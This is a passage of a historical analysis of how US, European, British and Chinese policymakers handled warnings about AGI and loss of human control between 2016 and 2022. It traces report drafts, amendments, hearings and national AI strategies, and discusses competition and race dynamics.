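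The framing around this passage was less neutral. The officials called the scenario it described a "dystopian vision" and said readers might have met it in science fiction stories or heard it from "influential industry leaders". They then attributed "a more positive view", in which intelligent systems work as safe assistants and teammates, to "many researchers". A reader would conclude that novelists and businessmen were worried and scientists were not. The officials did not mention that academics such as Russell and Bostrom were also worried, although they had cited Russell's textbook two pages earlier for a classification of AI and cited Bostrom elsewhere.

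The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with current problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. They thought prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but that it should not be the main driver of policy.

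This argument is clever because, if it works, the government can do its job without deciding whether Bostrom or his critics are right.

### Would the policies really be the same?

The answer depends on the policy. The table below applies the argument to four that governments might consider.

| Policy | Fears justified | Fears not justified | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Fund it heavily, including work on controlling superhuman systems | Fund it to make cars, robots and medical software reliable | In kind, but not in scale |
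| Security standards | Set them, and guard the most capable models against theft by foreign states | Set them for ordinary products and networks | Mostly |
| Model licensing | Build expertise and legal powers before a dangerous model exists | Avoid it, because it delays useful products | No |
| Treaty preparation | Start early, because negotiation and methods of inspection take years | Discuss weapons, trade and research, and little else | No |

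The argument is strongest for research and security. A robot that disables its own vision is a problem even if superintelligence never arrives, and learning how to prevent this may teach researchers something useful about more powerful systems. In a passage quoted by MIRI, AAAI similarly told the White House that losing control of AI was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems".

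Andrew Critch, who sent a separate submission from MIRI, explained why this might fail. In machine learning, he wrote, it is often quicker to build something and see what happens than to predict the result. He thought this was acceptable for current systems, but that superintelligent ones would require a theory of how they would behave before anybody ran them, even in a test. Moore's list of bad outcomes works if developers can think of the important failures and survive the first one. If a system can fail in ways its developers never imagined, and the first serious failure is irreversible, practice with weaker systems only partly prepares them. The "same policies" argument depends mainly on whether advanced systems could fail this way, and the officials did not discuss that question.

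Licensing and treaties, by contrast, are worthwhile mainly if the fears are right. The National Science and Technology Council made 23 recommendations, but did not propose licensing AI models or preparing an agreement on AGI. It did recommend a strategy for international engagement on AI, but the topics the State Department expected to watch were privacy, self-driving cars and long-term employment.

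The officials limited their claim to the near and medium term, and their argument was close to correct as a judgement about which rules to impose in the winter of 2016–17. The most impressive AI systems in October 2016 played board games and labelled photographs. It is not clear what a licensing authority could usefully have licensed then, and a law from that year might have regulated the wrong thing. The respondents to the request for information generally opposed broad regulation, and so did MIRI.

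The argument is weaker as advice about preparation. A government that waits until a dangerous system exists before hiring experts, drafting powers and sounding out other countries may finish too late. The argument also treats the question as having only two answers, although officials had to act without knowing which was true. Suppose that a licensing system costs $50 million to prepare and has a 1% chance of being needed, and that it would then prevent $50 billion of damage. The money would be wasted 99 times out of 100, but the average benefit would be $500 million, ten times the cost. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would reasonably refuse to pay. The example shows only that officials needed to estimate how likely the fears were to be right, a step that the argument for "almost exactly the same policies" let them skip.

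The recommendations only weakly reflected even the argument's call for more research. One was that the government should prioritise basic and long-term AI research, but it did not mention control. Another was that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies should work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. It included no request for any agency to act or spend money.

The companion *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published at the same time, dealt better with long-term safety. One passage acknowledged that AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software, and called for research on ways to confine such systems during testing and keep them to their designers' goals. The plan set research priorities but provided no budget for them.

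### Watching for warning signs

The October report's most practical response to AGI was a plan to watch for signs that it was approaching. At the workshops, officials asked researchers which milestones would be signs of this. Some researchers suggested success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method replacing several specialised ones. A third group suggested breakthroughs on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. The officials' example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

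The officials recommended that the AI subcommittee track these milestones, report regularly to senior officials and consider telling the public. They also wanted the government to monitor progress abroad and companies to keep it informed about their own. The list was good. Within seven years, general-purpose chatbots could translate between many languages and write Russian verse, long before any robot could clean an ordinary house. But the officials did not say what the government should do when a milestone was reached.

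President Barack Obama took the same approach in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", as MIRI quoted him, and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, such as hostile states and other attackers breaking into computer systems, perhaps with an algorithm designed only to get nuclear codes. He and his colleagues had spoken to Musk and others about superintelligence, he said, and he thought there was "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

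Obama didn't mock the idea, but he didn't treat it as urgent either. His confidence depended on the warning coming early enough for people to act before the danger arrived. Brad Sherman had also expected decades of warning when he compared engineered intelligence with the atomic bomb, but he concluded that the government should use those decades to prepare.

### The Senate hearing

On 30 November 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office described it as the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. In his opening statement, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz spoke about growth, jobs, privacy and the danger of losing the lead to China or Russia, but did not mention machines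 escaping human control.

During questions, Cruz brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk was right to fear "summoning the demon", according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat, and Moore called current AI systems "idiot savants" that could handle only very specific kinds of data. But the witnesses also agreed that it was time to start thinking about such dangers, and Horvitz said that imagining bad outcomes was a useful way to prevent them.

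The association represents academic and industrial computing researchers and lobbies for research funding, and Moore sat on its government affairs committee. Its account may therefore give extra weight to the witnesses' requests for money. But journalists described the priorities in much the same way. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) said that China, India and others would overtake the United States unless it trained more experts. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported that questions such as who pays when an intelligent computer makes a mistake seemed more pressing than general AI. Inverse reported that when Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, quoted Musk, he cited Musk's prediction that robots would take people's jobs.

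Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had the most reason of any witness to discuss superintelligence. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research company less than a year old, and Musk was one of its two chairmen. According to The Register, Brockman told the senators that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more useful to work on questions people could already answer. The early end of that range was 2026, but nobody appears to have pressed him about it.

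Brockman's written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, went further than his spoken remarks. He wrote that AI was moving "from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", meaning systems that could solve many kinds of task and improvise when they ran into trouble. He asked the government to measure AI progress and forecast important applications. He also wanted industry and government to work on safety from the start, because the internet's designers had left security until later and that decision was still causing problems. But he did not mention extinction or loss of control, and he ended by saying the United States must lead in developing AI.

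In his written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) addressed the subject more directly. After several pages on hospitals, roads and schools, he wrote that some people feared that smart systems might modify themselves and change how they operated. He did not name those people or judge whether they were right. He listed the fear alongside cyberattacks and unforeseen side effects, and wrote, "These classes of concern frame directions for R&D." He then described possible work, such as mathematical proofs that a system will stay within set limits and designs that fail safely. He was applying the ordinary-engineering frame to a danger that Bostrom thought might leave no second chance.

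### Encouragement or reassurance?

MIRI welcomed the White House report, calling the result "very promising" and writing that the recommendations on AGI "strike us as reasonable". Officials had just said that MIRI's central concern should have little influence on policy, but they had also endorsed both things MIRI had asked for, research and no broad regulation. MIRI was an outsider hoping to be taken seriously, and it could reasonably see progress in a White House document that explained an intelligence explosion without ridicule two years after *Superintelligence*.

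Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had argued for democratic control of AI since 2002, criticised the officials' report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). He objected to its statement that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing, and thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were a better comparison. He suspected that the officials knew the mobile computing comparison underestimated AI and had "offered it to avoid alarming the public". He wanted people to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful systems, much as it already monitored nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

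Hibbard was right that the comparison with mobile computing was feeble. His proposal for detecting powerful systems is another policy whose value depends heavily on whether the fears are justified. His charge about motive is much weaker. He offered no draft, email or witness to support it, and he assumed that clever officials must have shared his view of AI, when AAAI and the ACM group had just told them that most experts did not share it. Officials determined to avoid alarm would also have had little reason to print the word "extinct". The simplest explanation is that they believed what most of the AI researchers they consulted had told them, though they may also have chosen a soothing tone.

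The tone reached the public. The day after the report came out, Stephanie Mlot published a news story titled *White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots* (2016).

Human extinction and loss of control both appear in a single sentence on page 8 of the October 2016 report, although some later accounts claim that US government documents from that year never mentioned either. The mistake is understandable, because neither superintelligence nor extinction appears in the four-page executive summary or in any of the 23 recommendations. An official who read only those parts would have learned about self-driving cars, drones and the need for more people with AI skills, but not that the White House had considered human extinction.

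## How European institutions drafted and removed warnings, 2016 to 2019

Four months before the White House published its sentence on human extinction, a politician from Luxembourg put a similar warning into a draft resolution of the European Parliament. Her colleagues cut most of it before the vote. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, shortened its passage on long-term risks and removed the phrase "red lines". The surviving drafts and the members' later complaints make it fairly clear what was removed, but less clear why.

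### One recital, from draft to vote

The Parliament cannot propose laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. The group's chair, the Socialist Mady Delvaux, presented her text on 31 May 2016 as the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). A resolution of this kind lists its reasons in recitals, which begin with "whereas", and then its requests in numbered paragraphs.

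In recital I, Delvaux warned that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". Unless people prepared, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps also its ability to decide its own future and "to ensure the survival of the species".

Few of her requests had much to do with this. She wanted a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance, a European agency, and rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. She came closest to the problem of control in a model licence under which designers were to fit kill switches, and in a request that the Commission update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could then predict. Her explanatory statement covers liability, privacy, jobs and care robots, but not human survival.

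In October 2016, members of the European Parliament proposed changes, which the Parliament published without reasons. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas (later prime minister of Estonia) and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete the recital. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the forecast but cut the mention of danger, leaving a sentence that broke off at "in a manner". Angel Dzhambazki and Notis Marias, both from the conservative group, softened the wording. Delvaux herself proposed a vaguer date.

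The committee settled its text, the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, in January 2017. The full European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February.

| Version | When AI might surpass people | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2016 (recital I) | "within the space of a few decades" | People lose control of AI, and perhaps of their destiny and survival |
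| Schaake, Kallas, van Miltenburg | Deleted | Deleted |
| Voss | Unchanged | Deleted |
| Dzhambazki | Unchanged | The same dangers, but "at some future point" and only "if not closely monitored" |
| Marias | Unchanged, but AI surpasses people only "to some degree" | Unchanged |
| Delvaux | "in a long-term perspective" | Unchanged |
| Committee text, January 2017 (recital Q) | "in the long-term" | Deleted |
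| Adopted text, February 2017 (recital P) | "in the long-term" | Deleted |

The committee had in effect combined Delvaux's date with Voss's cut. This shortened the English recital from 63 words to 16. The committee kept the claim that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, but removed "a few decades", the condition about preparing, and the warnings of danger to control, destiny and survival.

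The committee also strengthened the requests on human control. In paragraph 3 of its text, members called it essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", which Delvaux's draft had not demanded. They also accepted a new recital from Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, on building human control and checks into automated decisions. Delvaux had asked for research with "short-term verification" of its results, but the committee asked for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and for a public dialogue about them as soon as possible. All of these changes survived the final vote.

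The Parliament therefore told the Commission to keep people in control but no longer explained how they might lose control. The demand appears in a paragraph about robots complementing human abilities and children and elderly people growing attached to robots, so readers would probably think of care homes rather than superintelligence.

The committee also dropped Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. It replaced a recital on the physical danger from faulty or hacked robots with a text by Schaake and van Miltenburg about developers building in security and accepting legal liability. Marias had wanted to mention Stephen Hawking's objections to AI, but the committee left them out. It kept Delvaux's reference to Frankenstein's monster in the first recital.

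### Why robot personhood made the news

Press coverage focused on two other parts of the resolution, the idea that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" and the use of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Under those laws, a robot may not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority.

Electronic personhood was a good story because it was a proposal people could support or oppose, whereas the survival recital came with no proposal. Delvaux had asked the Commission to explore, among other options, a legal status under which the most sophisticated robots would have rights and obligations, including paying for damage. The Austrian Socialist Evelyn Regner pointed out that companies already have legal personality without anyone thinking they are human. But electronic personhood suggested robots with human rights, and religious and family groups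 campaigned against it. In *European Parliament*, the bioethics news service Gènéthique quoted one group that called the idea "unacceptable".

Journalists could also easily mock Delvaux's draft as legislation based on fiction. It opened with Frankenstein, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, and a footnote printed Asimov's laws in full. But Delvaux used the laws seriously, arguing that they must bind the people who design and operate robots because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

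The committee had cut the warning by the time reporters took most interest. Its press release of 12 January 2017, *Robots* (European Parliament, 2017), led with ethical standards and liability for accidents involving driverless cars. Verdict, a business technology site, picked out the kill switch for "rogue robots". At least one blog, Future Timeline (2017), quoted the sentence about "a few decades" that January, after the committee had removed it.

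Politicians had much the same priorities as the press when they debated the resolution on 15 February. According to the multilingual transcript, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), Delvaux spoke about liability, data, jobs and basic income, and did not mention machines surpassing people. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared her report to a cheap pulp novel and called robot personhood a bioethical "no-go". Laura Ferrara of Italy's Five Star Movement briefly mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence. Gilles Lebreton of the French far right predicted that this would happen in the near future, which went further than Delvaux's draft. No one in the debate objected to the missing warning.

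The Commission was even more reassuring. Its research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, told members of the Parliament that people could turn to creative and social work "where robots cannot and will never replace us". The next day the Parliament voted for a text stating that AI might one day surpass human intellect. Six years later, the Commission's president quoted a warning about extinction from AI.

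Members adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Delvaux complained on Twitter of a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". Her tweet followed her defeat over basic income and is not evidence about recital I. None of the separate recorded votes that Parltrack lists on parts of the text concerned the shortened warning.

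### The expert group and its red lines

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018 and the final version, the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019.

The best account of the drafting is *No red lines*, for which the journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told them that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. In the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger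 added a red line against AI that people can no longer understand and control.

The differences between the December draft and the April text are less dramatic than some members suggested:

- **Red lines:** By April neither this phrase nor "non-negotiable" appeared anywhere. The group wrote instead of "concerns" and of "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger said that no non-negotiable principle was left. This is too strong, because the final text still puts some rights, such as human dignity, beyond any balancing.
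- **Longer-term concerns:** In December the group had a section on conscious machines, artificial moral agents and an AGI that might improve itself without supervision. It considered them very unlikely but potentially very harmful, and admitted that members disagreed about the section. Klöver and Fanta write that the section then disappeared completely except for a footnote. In fact a few sentences remained, recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns. The examples moved into the footnote, which added that many members found them unrealistic.

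A reader of the final guidelines could still learn that some experts worried about superintelligence, but only by reading the small print.

Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", meaning that companies hold debates about ethics to postpone or prevent binding law. In his article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he dismissed the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also called them the best in the world on the subject and said the United States and China had nothing comparable.

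Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about risks from AI, had helped Metzinger draft some passages towards the end. The day after the guidelines were published, he reported in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that none of their work had got into the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his complaint that the real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". He did not say who had rejected their text or why.

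Most of what is known about the industry members' arguments comes from their opponents. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks of AI. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, made sure that AI was presented favourably and that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Her organisation, whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, saw little need for stricter laws. Neither the expert group nor the Commission appears to have directly answered the charge of ethics washing.

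Some evidence supports the delay that Metzinger described. The group had also promised recommendations on regulation, but it suspended that work in November 2018 because members feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The delay helped companies that wanted no new law, whether or not anyone planned it. But the charge was mostly wrong as a prediction that ethics would replace regulation. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which prohibits some kinds of social scoring and restricts facial recognition, both on Metzinger's list.

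### Doubt, industry or compromise?

People in both institutions had real scientific doubts. In the plenary debate, Kallas told colleagues that anyone who thought of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* would "get it wrong", and Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, wanted legislators to "keep our vision closer to the ground". Both were speaking about robots in general, a month after the committee had cut the recital. But Kallas's remarks were consistent with her earlier position, as Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* records that she also moved to delete the reference to Frankenstein. The committee also removed "unbounded prosperity", which fits a general dislike of long-range predictions.

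Doubt does not explain well what the committee chose to cut. Members kept the boldest forecast in recital I, that AI might surpass human intellect. A person can accept that forecast and still doubt that it would be dangerous, but nobody on the committee put that argument on record. The committee's own adviser, the lawyer Nevejans, had taken the danger seriously. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study completed that October, she wrote that Delvaux's point about keeping control was "worth reiterating". She also advised the committee to drop Asimov's laws and any mention of robot consciousness. The committee removed the words about robots becoming self-aware, but it kept Asimov's laws and cut the warning about control that she had endorsed.

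Doubt about long-term risks is the better-supported explanation for what happened to the expert group's section on them. Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both academics, threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in. Floridi had recently agreed to join an ethics board at Google, but that is weak evidence that he was speaking for industry. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he disagreed with Dignum and Floridi about whether a public document should discuss an unlikely disaster.

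Industry pressure is the best explanation for the loss of the red lines. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats and their lobby associations held three more, giving industry half the group, while experts in ethics held four. Metzinger and Pachl independently blamed industry members. But both were on the losing side, and Bergmann, who had helped write the red lines, came from a company himself.

The evidence of such pressure on the Parliament's recital is much weaker. Members did worry about harming European firms. They inserted "without stifling innovation" into the second recital and accepted a line from Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Socialist, saying that rules must not affect research and development. Nevejans advised the committee against the term "smart robot", partly because Western fears could hamper the industry, but she supported the warning in recital I. No published amendment or speech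 shows a company asking for the recital to be removed, and politicians may want to protect an industry without being lobbied by it.

The wish for consensus is clearest in the texts themselves. Gènéthique counted 64 compromise amendments when the committee voted in January 2017, and the new recital looks like another compromise. The liberals removed the mention of a threat to the species, Delvaux kept a sentence about AI surpassing people, and Andersson gained his safeguards. Metzinger recalled in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the expert group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him to take out "non-negotiable", and that other members wanted a "positive vision". The references to "some of us" and "many others" in the footnote on superintelligence suggest that the group could not agree but had to publish anyway.

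Compromise can explain why people accepted a weaker text, but somebody must first have objected to the stronger one. The evidence about the expert group at least includes objectors' names and a reported threat to resign, but for recital I there are only five amendments, with no reasons given.

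## National strategies put competition first, 2017 to 2022

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and asked for early regulation. Five days later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese plan got far more attention from other governments. Over the next five years dozens of them published AI strategies. Most were about growth, jobs and military strength, and had no more than a sentence or two on losing control of advanced AI.

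### Musk and the governors

Musk spent much of his time at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, discussing electric cars, solar power and rockets. When the conversation turned to AI, he said he had seen the most advanced systems and that people should be really concerned. He expected nobody to react until robots were killing people in the street. He said regulators normally wait for a series of disasters and a public outcry before they act, but that with AI this would be too late.

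Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, replied that he still did not understand what rules Musk wanted, beyond slowing down, and that policymakers do not usually regulate ahead of entrepreneurs. Musk answered that the government should first set up an agency to learn what AI companies were doing, and write rules once it understood. No state appears to have set up such an agency.

Ducey had a point, since Musk was asking for regulation before he could say what should be in it. But the first step Musk proposed was modest. White House officials had made a similar proposal nine months earlier, asking companies to keep the government informed of their progress.

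The objection also fitted the way Ducey ran Arizona. In December 2016 California regulators told Uber to get a permit for its self-driving cars. Ducey invited the company to bring them to Arizona, and it did. In March 2018 one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, and Ducey suspended the tests. California's caution had sent the cars, and the risk they posed, to a neighboring state. National governments worried about the same problem on a larger scale.

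### Beijing's plan

China's State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition", according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by specialists in Chinese technology policy. The council noted that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a national strategy. It wanted China to catch up by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). It also wanted AI to support military command and help keep society stable.

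Early in their strategy, Chinese officials mentioned possible damage to employment, privacy and international relations, and promised "safe, reliable, and controllable development". It is hard to tell how much of this was about machines escaping control, because in Chinese technology policy "controllable" often means that foreign suppliers cannot tamper with a product or cut it off. The officials planned to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

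The officials came closest to Musk's worry when they promised to study "robot alienation" with other countries. They didn't define the phrase, which might refer to machines that turn against their makers or, in a more Marxist sense, to people who feel estranged in a world of machines. They proposed no action on it beyond study and international cooperation. Elsewhere they set a research goal for systems that combine people and machines, whose learning should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

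The plan's last instructions were for officials to use the media to make the healthy development of AI "a consensus in all of society", and to guide public opinion promptly when AI raised social or legal problems. This left little room for open argument about whether to build superhuman machines, although Chinese officials spoke more openly about loss of control from 2024.

### A committee on AGI and a commission on winning

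In December 2017 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. It would have created an advisory committee with 19 voting members from universities, companies, civil society and unions. The bill defined General AI almost word for word as the White House had in 2016, as "a notional future artificial intelligence system" at least as advanced as a person, but it required emotional and social behaviour as well as thinking.

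The committee's first duty was to advise the Commerce Department on the development of both AGI and narrow AI. The drafters listed ten subjects for this advice, starting with American competitiveness and including retraining, bias and rural communities. They did not list loss of control, and the committee would have had no instruction to ask whether AGI was dangerous.

In *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Senator Todd Young's office presented the bill as a way to help AI development continue. The lawyer John Frank Weaver wrote in *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2018) that the bill's separate definition of AGI was unnecessary because AGI was "not happening any time soon". He still wanted the government to regulate AI and hoped the bill would lead to a law that did. The Senate version died in committee, according to the U.S. Congress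 record.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the annual defence act of 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told Congress in March 2021 that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that "we should embrace the AI competition." They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories.

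They also warned that AI would not stay in "the realm of science fiction". They expected the country's enemies to use it soon in cyberattacks and cheap armed drones.

Neither the commissioners' letter nor any of the 16 chapter titles in NSCAI's *The Final Report* mentions general AI. The commissioners listed it last of five research frontiers in a background section, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, after subjects such as running AI on small devices. They ended that section with hopes for better translation and disaster response.

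The commissioners took loss of control most seriously in the context of war. They gave one chapter to autonomous weapons and another to whether people could justifiably trust AI systems. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China, but they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Their mandate was to address "national security and defense needs", which clearly covered the risk of a machine escalating a crisis but less obviously covered the risk of one resisting its own developers.

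### A warning on page 60

In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published in April 2018, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, concluded that Britain could not outspend the United States or China but could compete by leading in AI ethics. The committee concentrated on existing technology and thought that many popular hopes and fears about AI did not match reality. Its chapter on risk covers legal liability, crime and autonomous weapons. The committee complained that the Ministry of Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's broader intentions, which no weapon of the time could do.

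The peers came closest to the problem of control in the last of five principles they proposed for an ethical code, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. They also asked the government to hold a summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on an international framework for ethical AI. Ministers did not hold it, and the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023 had a different purpose.

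The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) gave AGI more weight. In the foreword, two ministers promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower" with "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". But the strategy also said that, even if AGI seemed like science fiction, worry about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field" (p. 17). It linked to a 2016 article by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence".

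Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy said on page 60 that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system is one whose goals conflict with what people want. No other major government had been so direct in a national strategy. Britain had Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the AI company DeepMind in London, so its officials may have met more people who held this view.

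The government's planned actions were weaker. It promised to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments, and to work with security officials and researchers on preventing catastrophes. These were the last two of ten actions on governance, and they came with no new powers or budget. Ten months later, in a policy paper on regulating AI, the government told regulators to focus on high-risk concerns and not on "hypothetical" ones.

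On 22 September 2021, the day the strategy came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson raised human extinction in a speech on climate change to the UN General Assembly. He compared humanity to a reckless 16-year-old and quoted the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks our species is "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson did not mention AI, though he had raised its dangers at the UN in 2019 in a joke about "pink-eyed terminators". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from non-aligned AI.

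António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had discussed existential risk and AI twelve days earlier in his report *Our Common Agenda*. He called for a better effort to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed a regular report on global dangers. He discussed AI mainly in a separate part about a proposed agreement on digital technology, where he called for regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". He more likely had human rights in mind than a machine's goals, which is what safety researchers mean by "aligned". Governments adopted the digital agreement in 2024.

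### How a race makes caution look expensive

An official can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose precautions, if she thinks a rival's lead is more dangerous. Suppose her government can hold back a powerful AI system for a year of testing. The tests would lower the chance of a disastrous accident from 10% to 5%, but the delay would raise the chance that a rival gets there first from 30% to 60%. Testing is then worthwhile only if the accident would be more than six times as bad as the rival's lead. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out any accident the rival might cause.)

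Even if two people agree on every estimate, one who thinks the accident could kill everyone will choose to test, while one who regards the rival's victory as the worst possible outcome will not. If the rival also agreed to spend a year on testing, the delay would do very little harm, but each government would have to trust the other to keep its word.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled an AI race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but the less careful the winner is, the higher the chance of disaster. In this model, adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's progress increases it too, because teams that know they are close have the most reason to take less care. This is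 only a model, but it suggests that monitoring foreign progress as a safety measure could make a race more dangerous.

The competition frame also reinforced itself, as policymakers in one country cited the plans of others. Chinese officials justified their 2017 plan partly by pointing to the strategies of developed countries. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI cited a translation of that plan to argue that China was "organized, resourced, and determined to win the technology competition".

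Fears about AGI can add to the case for racing. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Beijing's plan aimed at a "first mover advantage". They took this to imply an ever-widening lead, since AI might learn to make better versions of itself. Their argument made I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion a reason to worry about who builds AGI first. In the plan's opening lines, the phrase looks more like ordinary industrial policy. But Hannas and colleagues did find Chinese companies working towards general AI, including Alibaba, whose research academy said in 2021 that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. Hannas and colleagues proposed a system for tracking such work.

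Schmidt later founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, that took the idea further. In January 2025 it advised the president, in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, on how to beat China to AGI with programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### Was there a race?

The people who said so had good evidence. Beijing had published targets and dates. NSCAI's draft describes Chinese espionage, recruitment of foreign talent and state support for companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. China was already using AI to watch and repress its Uyghur minority, so people elsewhere had reason to care whose technology spread. If China was going to develop advanced AI anyway, American restraint would not remove the danger and might leave the most important decisions to a government with little respect for individual liberty.

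The language about competition with China was more alarming than the figures, which pointed to a strong competitor more than to an imminent American defeat. *The American AI Century* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, reported that the US share of the world's research spending had fallen from 69% in 1960 to 28% in 2016, and that China had overtaken the United States in funding for AI start-ups in 2017. But it also reported that five big American technology companies spent $80.5 billion on research in 2018, nearly nine times as much as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent together, though not all of this was for AI. The Chinese government's spending on AI research was unclear.

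In the foreword to the CNAS report, Robert Work wrote that the United States should respond as it had to the space race. Thirteen months later, his own commission said in a draft report that the comparison was poor, because Soviet and American scientists had worked separately while Chinese and American scientists shared research projects, talent and supply chains. In its final report, the commission said the United States could compete without ending joint research, as Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

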